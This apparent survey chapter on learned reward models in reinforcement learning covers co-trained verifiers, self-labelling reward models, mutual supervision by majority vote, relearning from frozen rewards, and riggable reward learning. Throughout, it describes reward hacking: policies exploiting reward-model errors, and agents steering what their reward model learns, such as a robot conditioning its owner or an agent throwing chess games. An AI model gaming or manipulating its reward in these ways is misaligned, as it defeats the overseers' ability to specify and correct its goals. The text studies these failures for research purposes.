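A final answer earns one reward, which does not show which step of a long solution went wrong. PRIME, a method from 2025, turns final outcomes into rewards for individual steps and updates those rewards during policy training. Its reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for each token $y_t$, a word or part of a word, compares the probability that this model gives it with the probability from a fixed reference model:

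$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The token rewards, summed over the whole response, have to predict whether the final answer was correct. Training on outcomes therefore changes the token rewards without anyone having to label the steps.

A single outcome constrains only the total of the step rewards. For a solution with three steps, rewards of 2, 0 and 0 fit the outcome as well as rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The reward model can tell the steps apart only by comparing many solutions. The reward for a false step falls if the step appears mostly in failed solutions, but it can stay high if the step often appears in solutions that still reach the right answer.

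PRIME depends on outcomes that are clearly right or wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, used it to train a Qwen3-4B policy on open-ended instructions. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares responses, fell from 50.0% to 43.4%. They attribute this to the lack of definite right and wrong answers in such tasks.

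Other systems train a verifier, a language model that checks solutions, alongside the policy that writes them. In RL Tango (2025), the policy and the verifier take turns training. The verifier assesses each step and then the whole solution, and it receives a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) includes a critic that judges open-ended responses and keeps training on tasks with checkable results. This approach relies on the critic's judgement carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, which can't be confirmed by testing it on checkable tasks alone.

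Mathematical proofs are harder to grade because there is no final answer to compare. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek first trained a verifier on experts' grades of proofs. As the policy improved and its proofs became harder to grade, the company ran the verifier many times on each proof, checked whether the faults it reported were real, and used the combined verdict as a new label. The extra computing can remove random mistakes, but a fault that the verifier consistently overlooks would still reach the training data.

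In RLAC (2025), a critic identifies the most likely flaw in a response, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external validator tests that one point. The critic receives a reward only for flaws that the validator confirms, so it gains nothing from inventing plausible ones. The policy receives a reward when the validator finds no fault. If one of the 30 claims in a biography is false, checking a single claim at random finds it about 3% of the time, while a good critic directs that check to the false claim. The system still misses any error that the critic never identifies.

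### Labels from the reward model's own scores

SAVE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, updates a reward model with neither human labels nor an answer key. The reward model gets a second output, the anchor $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. The system then compares each response's score with the anchor:

$$a(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

Responses that score above the anchor become positive examples, and those that score below it become negative ones. Training pushes both groups' scores further from the anchor, then updates the anchor using the new average. At first, the system discards responses that score close to the anchor, but it gradually admits more of them. It skips any prompt whose remaining responses all fall on one side of the anchor.

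Every label comes from the current scores, so a response wrongly scored well above the anchor becomes a positive example. The filter makes this more likely because it keeps extreme scores first, and exploited errors often produce extreme scores.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found an improvement. They started from a public 3-billion-parameter reward model and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. These results use responses from Qwen3-4B, except in the first two rows, which need no policy.

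| Update to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More training on existing labelled pairs | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring response beats lowest-scoring one | 76.1% |
| Group's average score replaces the learned anchor | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE with a policy in training | 77.3% |

All the self-labelling methods in the table use the reward model's own scores, but one dividing line between positive and negative examples raised accuracy slightly and another lowered it by more than seven points. The researchers explain that pairing the highest and lowest scores did not help because it trains the reward model to separate two responses even when they are equally good, so the model learns superficial differences. Splitting each group at its average may have a similar effect, since any difference in scores then produces both positive and negative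 examples.

Comparing frozen and training policies supports the case for fresh responses, but the difference was only 0.8 points. The difference was 0.3 points with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B policy, and the full method reached 76.7% with that policy. About 60% of the gain with Qwen3-4B came from two of the six benchmarks.

Qwen3-4B also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with SAVE (53.3%) than when trained on a frozen reward (51.7%). A new policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%. For the smaller policy, joint training raised the adjusted win rate from 16.3% to 17.9% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 24.4% to 21.6%. Language models judged all these comparisons, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the new responses.

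The paper gives a theoretical reason to train the reward model on responses from a changing policy. It proves that, under certain conditions, a policy trained for higher reward also produces responses on which the reward model's training loss is higher. One condition is that policy training exposes errors in the reward model. This explains how the policy can produce difficult examples, but they don't come with correct labels.

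R2M, introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), adds information about the policy instead of new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers that a network computes internally while processing text. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that in the policy's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, so the states carry some information about quality.

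In R2M, the reward model's language network stays frozen. A small added module selects information from the policy's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's internal summary of the response. At the start of training, the original summary has all the weight, and the hidden states gain weight as training continues. After each policy update, the system labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser, and trains only the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs.

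Huang and colleagues compared this with the same kind of self-labelling without hidden states. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-adjusted win rates, and the last column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the policy's summary of a Reddit post. All runs used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
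|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Self-labelling without hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, new module untrained | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling alone helped on conversation but lowered the summary result by more than eight points. Adding the hidden states turned that loss into a gain of about six points. The added module also gives R2M more capacity, so the table alone does not prove that the states were useful. A test that replaced the hidden states with random noise supports their usefulness, since the Llama policy then scored 25.4%, below its result with the frozen reward.

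Accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. R2M can therefore improve a reward model without new labels, probably by drawing on what the policy learned before reinforcement learning began. But the policy's hidden states can also contain its mistakes. If the policy represents a false claim much as it represents a true one, the reward model will not detect the error by reading those states.

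R2M uses a second training loss that is meant to spread the scores out when responses become too alike. After rescaling each group's scores to a fixed mean and spread, the loss rewards the model for concentrating its preference on fewer responses. Because of the rescaling, multiplying every gap between scores by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so it can make one response stand out from its group but cannot increase the overall size of the gaps. Removing this loss lowered the Llama policy's win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%.

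### When the majority is wrong

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argues that a policy and its evaluator often come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. Majority voting is a simple case, because the policy serves as its own evaluator. In TTRL (2025), the policy writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, so the reward changes whenever the most common answer changes.

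Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyse where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the correct answer, and treat all wrong answers as if they were the same. With three solutions, training has an effect only when they disagree. Two correct solutions and one wrong one push $p$ up, and one correct solution and two wrong ones push it down by the same amount. The average direction is therefore proportional to

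$$3p^2(1-p)-3p(1-p)^2=3p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. At $p=0.4$, for example, a correct majority with one dissenter occurs 28.8% of the time and a wrong one 43.2%. Yang and colleagues prove the same result for any odd number of solutions, three or more. In their model, a policy ends up always right if $p$ starts above one half and always wrong if it starts below.

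Such training can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a policy solves each of 60 problems with probability 0.7 and each of another 40 with probability 0.3, so its average accuracy is 54%. After training, it solves the first 60 every time and the other 40 never, which raises its accuracy to 60% but loses the correct answers it used to find 30% of the time on the harder problems. Its solutions to each problem now all agree, so they all earn the full reward, even when they are wrong.

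In practice, wrong answers differ from one another, so majority voting is safer than this model suggests. A correct answer with a probability of 30% is still the most common one if seven wrong answers have a probability of 10% each. Majority voting is most dangerous when a systematic mistake leads many solutions to the same wrong answer.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 42.1% to 47.3%, compared with 47.4% for training with the answer key. But with longer TTRL training, the majority answers became less accurate and performance collapsed. Two other methods that rewarded the policy for being confident in its own text led to excessively long responses and shrinking differences in reward.

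### Two models that supervise each other

In Co-RL, two language models each write several solutions, and each model is rewarded for matching the other's most common answer rather than its own. Each model is therefore both a policy and the source of the other's reward. The two models share no parameters and train at the same time.

In the same simplified setting, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that if both models learn at the same rate, both end up right when $p_A+p_B>1$ and both end up wrong when $p_A+p_B<1$. Suppose $p_A$ starts at 0.9 and $p_B$ at 0.2. Model B's majority answer is wrong, which lowers $p_A$, while model A's is correct, which raises $p_B$. Since $p_B$ rises above one half before $p_A$ falls below it, both models improve from then on.

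The exchange can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the models start with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of answering correctly, the sum is 0.9 and both end up wrong, whereas the first model would have stayed right if it had trained on its own majority answer. If every combination of starting probabilities were equally common, mutual supervision and self-supervision would both end at 50% average accuracy. Mutual supervision does better only if, when the models disagree, the correct one tends to be more consistent than the wrong one.

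In practice it usually helped. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models and trained them on mathematics problems without the answers. In the version shown here, one model in each pair received reworded problems to make the pair more diverse. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Co-RL | Training with the answer key |
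|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Co-RL's overall lead over training with the answer key comes entirely from a seven-point lead on GPQA, a science benchmark. Training with the answer key gave better results on all three mathematics benchmarks, which are closest to the training problems. The evidence that Co-RL beats TTRL is stronger. Because training two models takes twice as much compute as training one, the researchers also trained both models with TTRL and combined their answers. Pairs trained with Co-RL still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. In long runs, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each ended about 22 points higher with Co-RL than with TTRL in accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

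Updating the supervisor also helped. The larger Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.8% when supervised by a fixed Qwen2.5-3B and 57.4% when both models trained together. Joint training also raised the smaller model to 47.8%. The supervisor had no outside signal in either case, so its improvement came from the other model's answers.

Like the 1998 co-training method, Co-RL works best when the two models' errors are independent. To test for independence, Yang and colleagues gave 12 pairs of models 500 mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning. They measured the overlap in each pair's errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the two models succeed and fail independently and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same problems.

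| Models compared | Cohen's kappa | Problems that exactly one model solves |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.31 to 0.42 | 29% to 33% |
| Same family, or one model sampled twice | 0.51 to 0.58 | 19% to 25% |

Models from different families make less correlated errors than models from the same family, but their errors are far from independent. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both failed on 28.6% of the problems. Two models with the same combined accuracy but independent errors would both fail on at most 18.7%. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because some problems are hard for every model.

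For voting, it matters more whether the models give the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 1.8% of problems, compared with 5.2% for two samples from Qwen2.5-7B. When the two models make different mistakes, each answer counts against the other, although neither is right. The test used one solution per problem, while the rewards come from a majority vote over 12, which removes random slips but keeps systematic errors. The models might therefore share more errors in the rewards than in the test.

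Training then makes the models more alike. By the end, models from the same family gave the same majority answer on about 80% of problems, compared with 68% for models from different families and 60% when one of them also saw reworded problems. Across 12 training runs, lower agreement went with larger gains over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88. Agreement includes answers that both models get right, so these figures do not measure shared errors directly. But they suggest that pairing different models helps less as training continues, because each model learns to match the other.

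### One network for both roles

At the other extreme from Co-RL, a single network can act as both the policy and the reward model. This saves memory and computing. It could also help the reward model keep up with the policy, since any improvement in the policy's language ability would also be available for scoring.

Ziegler and colleagues tried, without success, to train one network with separate outputs for the policy and the reward. They had at most 60,000 reward labels but ran 2 million episodes of policy training, or about 33 episodes per label. Each policy update changes the shared parameters and can make the reward output less accurate. Training repeatedly on the labels could restore its accuracy, but the network would then start to memorise them. Their final system used two separate networks.

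URPO, a method from 2025, trains one network to both respond and score by treating scoring as another writing task. The model responds to some prompts, and for others it reads several candidate responses and writes a score for each. Preference data with known winners provides the reward for scoring, and problems with answer keys provide the reward for solutions. The model then scores its own responses to open-ended instructions. In the reported experiments, the model outperformed a policy trained with a separate reward model.

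This avoids part of the earlier difficulty, because one algorithm trains both skills on a mixture of examples and the scoring data doesn't have to support a separate output. But the comparison with the 2019 attempt is loose. URPO used a much more capable language model, a different algorithm and different tasks, any of which might explain its success.

A shared network also lacks the differences between models that Co-RL depends on. If it has learned something false, it may state it in a response and then score that response highly. The preference data and answer keys in URPO can correct such an error only if some example involves it. When one does, the correction may improve both the network's scoring and its responses. A separate reward model would have to learn the correction first, and the policy would then need further training to learn it from the rewards.

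## Rewards that work only for the policy they were trained with

Joint training produces both a policy and a reward model, which engineers can reuse to train another policy. In relearning, the strict version of this reuse, they freeze the reward model, train a new policy on it from random weights, and measure how much true reward the policy earns. In an early example from Ibarz and colleagues, agents trained on frozen rewards found loopholes in them.

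A jointly trained policy can behave well even if the learned reward doesn't describe the task correctly. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that most research tests only the policy's behavior. A reward model can train its own policy well if it accurately scores what that policy does at the time, but to describe the task it must also accurately score what other policies would do.

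### An error that the first policy never meets

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway between two rooms, and only work in the right-hand room has any value.

| Room | True reward | Learned reward, first round | Learned reward, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Left | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

At first the robot tries both rooms, but labellers see no clips of the left room, so the reward model's score of 0.2 for it is an estimate that no label has checked. The policy settles in the right room. All later labels concern that room, and fitting them changes weights that also affect the left room's score, which drifts up to 1.5. By then the policy has stopped going left. It gets a true reward of 1 on every run, and the reward model correctly ranks everything it does. A new policy trained on the final reward model tries both rooms, learns to go left because that room scores higher,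 and ends with a true reward of 0.

A new policy can also fail even if it never finds behaviour that the reward model overrates. If the reward model distinguishes good behaviour from excellent behaviour but scores all poor behaviour alike, a policy that starts out behaving poorly gets no guidance. This is the problem of low reward variance again. Razin and colleagues prove that it can cause one policy to learn quickly and another arbitrarily slowly from the same reward, even if both start with equal true reward. So a poor relearning result may mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or only that a policy that starts out poor cannot learn from it.

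### Better originals, worse successors

McKinney and colleagues studied relearning in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Their method resembled PEBBLE and also relabelled stored experience, but it had no practice phase before the first label. A simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the policy trained between rounds, so total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward, for a total of 50 new agents.

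With more training between rounds, the original agents earned more true reward and the new agents earned less. An engineer who looked only at the original agents would have picked the rewards that were worst for new agents.

The researchers hypothesise that this happens because of which behaviour the labels covered. In an example run with 8 million steps, the labelled clips were concentrated at high true reward, while those from a run with 1 million steps were spread over the whole range. A reward model trained mostly on good running may overfit to it and guide a randomly moving agent badly. If a policy needed 500,000 steps to learn to run well, half the labels, or 1,000, would come from before that point in the shorter run, compared with only 125 in the longer run.

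McKinney and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly, for instance by adding labels on poor running to the longer training runs. If the hypothesis is right, some techniques that help the original policy could harm later policies trained with the same reward model. QPA, which focuses on recent behaviour, and the 2017 Atari system, which dropped old labels, both concentrate the data on what the current policy does.

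The effect did not appear in a simpler test, where the agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to another. Training the original policy for longer did not significantly hurt new policies, which did slightly better than the originals. The learned reward did move further from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores harmless changes such as rescaling. The researchers suggest that in such a small world the original policy either finds the best behaviour for the learned reward in every round, leaving nothing different for a new policy to find, or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

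Another possible reason is that the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, instead of having new policies in the grid learn by trial and error. That calculation would reveal a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, but not one that only guides untrained policies poorly, which is the problem the hypothesis predicts.

### Five reward models instead of one

A second grid task did produce failures, with a clearer cause. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside and an outside room, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies typically stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outside room. The experiment used 20 random seeds. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With an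 ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about equally well with one reward model or five, so their performance did not reveal this difference.

McKinney and colleagues found that single networks gave some unvisited places very high scores, which they call reward delusions. Averaging five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the labels, lowered these peaks. Suppose the inside room scores 10, and each network's scores for unvisited places follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A single network has about a 2.3% chance of scoring a given unvisited place above 10. Among 100 such places with independent errors, the chance that at least one scores above 10 is 90%. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to $5/\sqrt5\approx2.2$ and that chance to about 0.04%. Real networks share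 some errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

Whether a learned reward works for a new policy also depends on how the reward network is trained. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics* (2022) trained a reward network to predict what happens next, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tested whether such rewards can train new policies. On two simulated walking tasks, new policies trained on the frozen reward closely matched or beat both jointly trained policies and ones trained on the true reward. With ordinary learned rewards, new policies ranged from worse to better than the jointly trained ones, depending on the number of labels. A new policy has one advantage over a jointly trained one, because its reward is fully trained from the first step and never changes.

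Relearning therefore does not always fail. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple, and that using ensembles or training the policy less may not help at a larger scale.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a reward that a person has written, instead of learning one from nothing. The written reward $r_{\text{proxy}}$ stays fixed, and a neural network learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

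$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows the action. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and a judge compares whole runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The correction is then fitted to all the labels so far by minimising

$$\text{loss}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+g)+\lambda_1\operatorname{mean}_{D^+}\!\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\operatorname{mean}_{D^-}\!\big[g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2\big]$$

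The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run, with later steps discounted. The second term discourages any correction on $D^+$, the pairs that the written reward already ranks as the judge does. The third term applies to $D^-$, the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and discourages corrections to the run that the judge preferred.

Suppose the written reward gives run A a total of 10 and run B a total of 6, but the judge prefers B. To put B ahead by 2, the correction can raise B by 6 or lower A by 6. Raising B adds $36\lambda_2$ to that pair's penalty and lowering A adds nothing, so the method tends to lower A. Lowering A is the right repair if A exploits the written reward. Without the two extra terms, the correction also raised the reward for mediocre actions of the reference policy. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink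 over the rounds so the method can still raise rewards that the person set too low.

The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards in three simulators, with three random seeds. For the last column, they trained the policies for many more steps than they had used during the repair.

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | New policies | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | cars block a motorway entrance to keep average speed high | near-optimal | no decline |
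| Pandemic lockdowns | no political cost for restrictions, so they stay too strict | near-optimal | improved |
| Glucose monitoring | the cost of insulin treatment outweighs the patient's health | near-optimal | eventually deteriorated |

One plausible reason for the good results is that the written reward applies to all behaviour, including that of a policy at the start of training. Another is that the reference policy keeps supplying runs that differ from the current policy's. The study did not test either explanation for relearning. Also, nothing forces the correction towards zero on unlabelled behaviour.

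The paper's theory has the same gap. The paper proves that if the best policy for the repaired reward stays the same from one round to the next, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, error-free labels on every pair of runs from the two policies. It would not cover another policy that was equally good under the repaired reward but whose runs nobody had compared.

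In glucose monitoring, the repaired reward trained new policies well for only about as long as policies had trained during the repair. Further optimisation led them to behaviour that the reward scored wrongly. The researchers advise retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the harm came from training the original policy for longer. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports a decline like that in glucose monitoring for reward networks built to train other agents. In two small control tasks, some of these networks first produced good policies and then made them worse.

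### Is a disposable reward good enough?

If only the policy will be deployed, the reward model may not need to work with other policies. McKinney and colleagues accept that engineers can discard the reward model if they need just a passable policy for the exact environment where that policy was trained. But they object to calling this reward learning, and describe it as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as only a helpful intermediate step.

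The argument for a disposable reward is sound for that narrow use. Labelling behaviour that the deployed policy will never produce does little to improve that policy, and the policy is no worse if the reward fails a relearning test. The argument is weaker if anyone uses the reward again.

The most common reason to reuse a learned reward is to train a new policy. Engineers may want a better learning algorithm or a different network, or the environment may change. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) proposes reusing a jointly trained reward model because it learns what the agent should achieve, while the policy learns how to achieve it. *DrS* (2024), which presents a way to learn reusable rewards for robots, argues that when the environment's dynamics change, retraining on the learned reward can be more efficient than transferring the old policy. *Trust Region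 Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a case where reusing the reward worked. A reward learned in a simulated lunar lander still trained a good policy after wind was added.

The match between reward and policy still matters for language models, even though a new policy usually starts from another pretrained model rather than from random weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models. Among reward models of the same lineage, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. When the reward model came from a different starting model or had been trained on different prompts, results dropped significantly, and some of the benchmark's top scorers did not improve the policy at all. The paper therefore recommends copying the training recipe of a good reward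 model rather than reusing the finished model. None of these reward models was trained jointly with a policy, so a reward model's usefulness can depend on the policy even without joint training.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a verifier trained to judge computer code rejected 91% of wrong programs with familiar kinds of error, but only 74% of wrong repairs written by independent systems. Its benefit did not depend on the generator trained in the same study, since using it in place of an untrained verifier raised the share of problems solved by 4.6 percentage points with the untrained generator and by 4.5 points with the trained one. In this test, the verifier chose among finished repairs, which exploits its errors much less than training a new policy against it would.

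*CoVerRL* (2026) reports that verifiers trained together with a generator were also good at judging responses from outside their own training. However, this was a benchmark result, and the policy trained on Cooper's frozen reward model failed even though that reward model had also done well on a benchmark.

With longer training, even the original policy becomes in effect a new one, because it moves on to behaviour that the labels may not cover. Some joint training methods also restart the policy. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by returning to the original language model in every round, so each new reward had to train a policy that had not produced the reward's latest labels. A reward that works only for the policy it was trained with would fail during this kind of training, before deployment.

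Learned rewards can also be used for audits. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it, much as a passenger can predict that a driver will reach the airport without predicting each turn. But auditing a reward that is accurate only along one policy's path reveals little about how another policy would behave.

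Their experiments also show that successful retraining does not prove a reward correct. They trained a reward model directly on the true reward, using an expert's moves in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal block. The agent covers the block when it arrives, and the reward model learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the block from the picture by hand, the model gave a reward of about 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal. New policies trained on this reward still did almost as well as ones trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. If the grid had contained an object that deleted the goals, an agent trained on this reward would have gone to that object instead.

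In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. To find what the reward depended on, they blurred parts of the screen and measured how much the predicted reward changed. This method treats every change in the prediction as equally important, including changes that don't affect which policy is best. When they removed the score display, the learned reward became much noisier, but a new policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

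## When the agent can influence the reward it is taught

The learned reward in the two-room example went wrong by accident, because the robot's movements left one room without labels. An agent can also get more reward by changing what its reward model learns. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits an error in its current reward. If a cleaning robot hides dirt under a rug, for example, a label on that behaviour would correct the error. But if the robot slowly gets its owner used to a dirty house, it changes the labels the owner gives. Later versions of the reward model then score poor cleaning highly, and further labels confirm those scores.

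### Rigged and influenced learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed an agent that learns its reward and acts on it in a single run. A complete history $h_n=a_1o_1\dots a_no_n$ lists the agent's $n$ actions and $n$ observations. A learning process $\rho$ turns each complete history into probabilities $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$ over possible reward functions $R$. This definition includes an agent that writes down its own reward and then reads it.

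In the running example, a child can ask one parent for career advice. The parent's answer determines whether the child adopts the banker reward function, which gives a reward of 10, or the doctor one, which gives 1.

A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift its expected outcome. Let $\xi$ be the agent's initial beliefs about its environment, and let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the sum

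$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, uses a coin to illustrate the condition. Suppose a tossed coin decides the reward. Looking at the coin settles the matter but leaves the expected outcome at half heads and half tails. Turning the coin to heads by hand shifts the expected outcome, so a process that allows this is riggable.

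Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition. The reward must depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the history may matter only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The child's learning process can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

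| Belief about the parents | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
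| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

In the second case, the child's choice makes no difference on average, but it decides the career whenever the parents disagree. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey compared an unriggable process to a medical treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment with no effect on any individual.

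An unriggable process can still give an agent an incentive to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent can expect more reward if it swaps them.

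### A policy that is worse for every reward

A riggable process can fail in a stranger way. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point under either reward function.

| Action | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward | Reward function learned | Value the agent maximises |
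|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both reward functions, yet the agent asks the mother. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent maximises its expected reward under whichever reward function it will have learned by the end.
2. The agent can predict how its actions will affect what it learns.
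3. The learning process is riggable.
4. The agent gains more from ending up with an easier reward function than it loses by steering the process there.

Together, these premises allow a policy to be optimal for the agent even though another policy would earn more reward under every reward function the agent might learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. The first premise is the main cause, because it makes the agent compare 9 points on the banker scale with 1 point on the doctor scale and count the change of scale as a gain.

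The fourth premise depends on the numbers. If asking the mother carried a 10-point penalty, asking her would be worth 0 and the agent would ask the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Every riggable process can therefore fail this way under some such relabelling, but a particular riggable system may not. They also prove that an unriggable process never leads to this failure.

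The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, in a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. The banker reward gave 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward gave 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each step subtracted 0.1. The mother's answer counted as the correct reward.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its correct reward | Correct reward with the repair |
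|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | take the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either answer equally likely | ask the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoided learning. As long as it had not asked a parent, its reward was an even mixture of the two functions, so the money was worth $10/2-0.1=4.9$. Asking either parent would have left it with the doctor reward, worth less than 1.

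The last column uses a counterfactual repair. The agent maximises the reward that it would have learned by following a fixed default policy $\pi_0$:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The default policy in the grid was to go straight to the mother. The agent could still visit the father, but his answer could no longer change the reward, so the agent had no reason to pick a parent in order to get an easier career.

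This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone must choose the default policy and work out what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must make many decisions in advance.

In joint training, using a counterfactual reward can bring back the problem that fresh labels are meant to solve, which is that the policy exploits the reward model's errors. If the default policy is a language model before reinforcement learning, the counterfactual reward is the one that labels on that model's responses would have produced. The simplest version is a frozen reward model trained on those responses. The new policy cannot influence this reward model but can still exploit its errors.

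An unriggable learning process does not guarantee a safe reward, because the reward function the agent learns may itself reward manipulation. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader describes an agent whose fixed reward is the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change which reward function it gets, so the process is unriggable, but it could still earn a high reward by drugging the teacher.

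### Why the standard loop usually lacks this incentive

Most of the training loops described so far violate the first premise, because they train the policy on the current reward model. That model gives no extra reward for an action that would make the next reward model give higher rewards.

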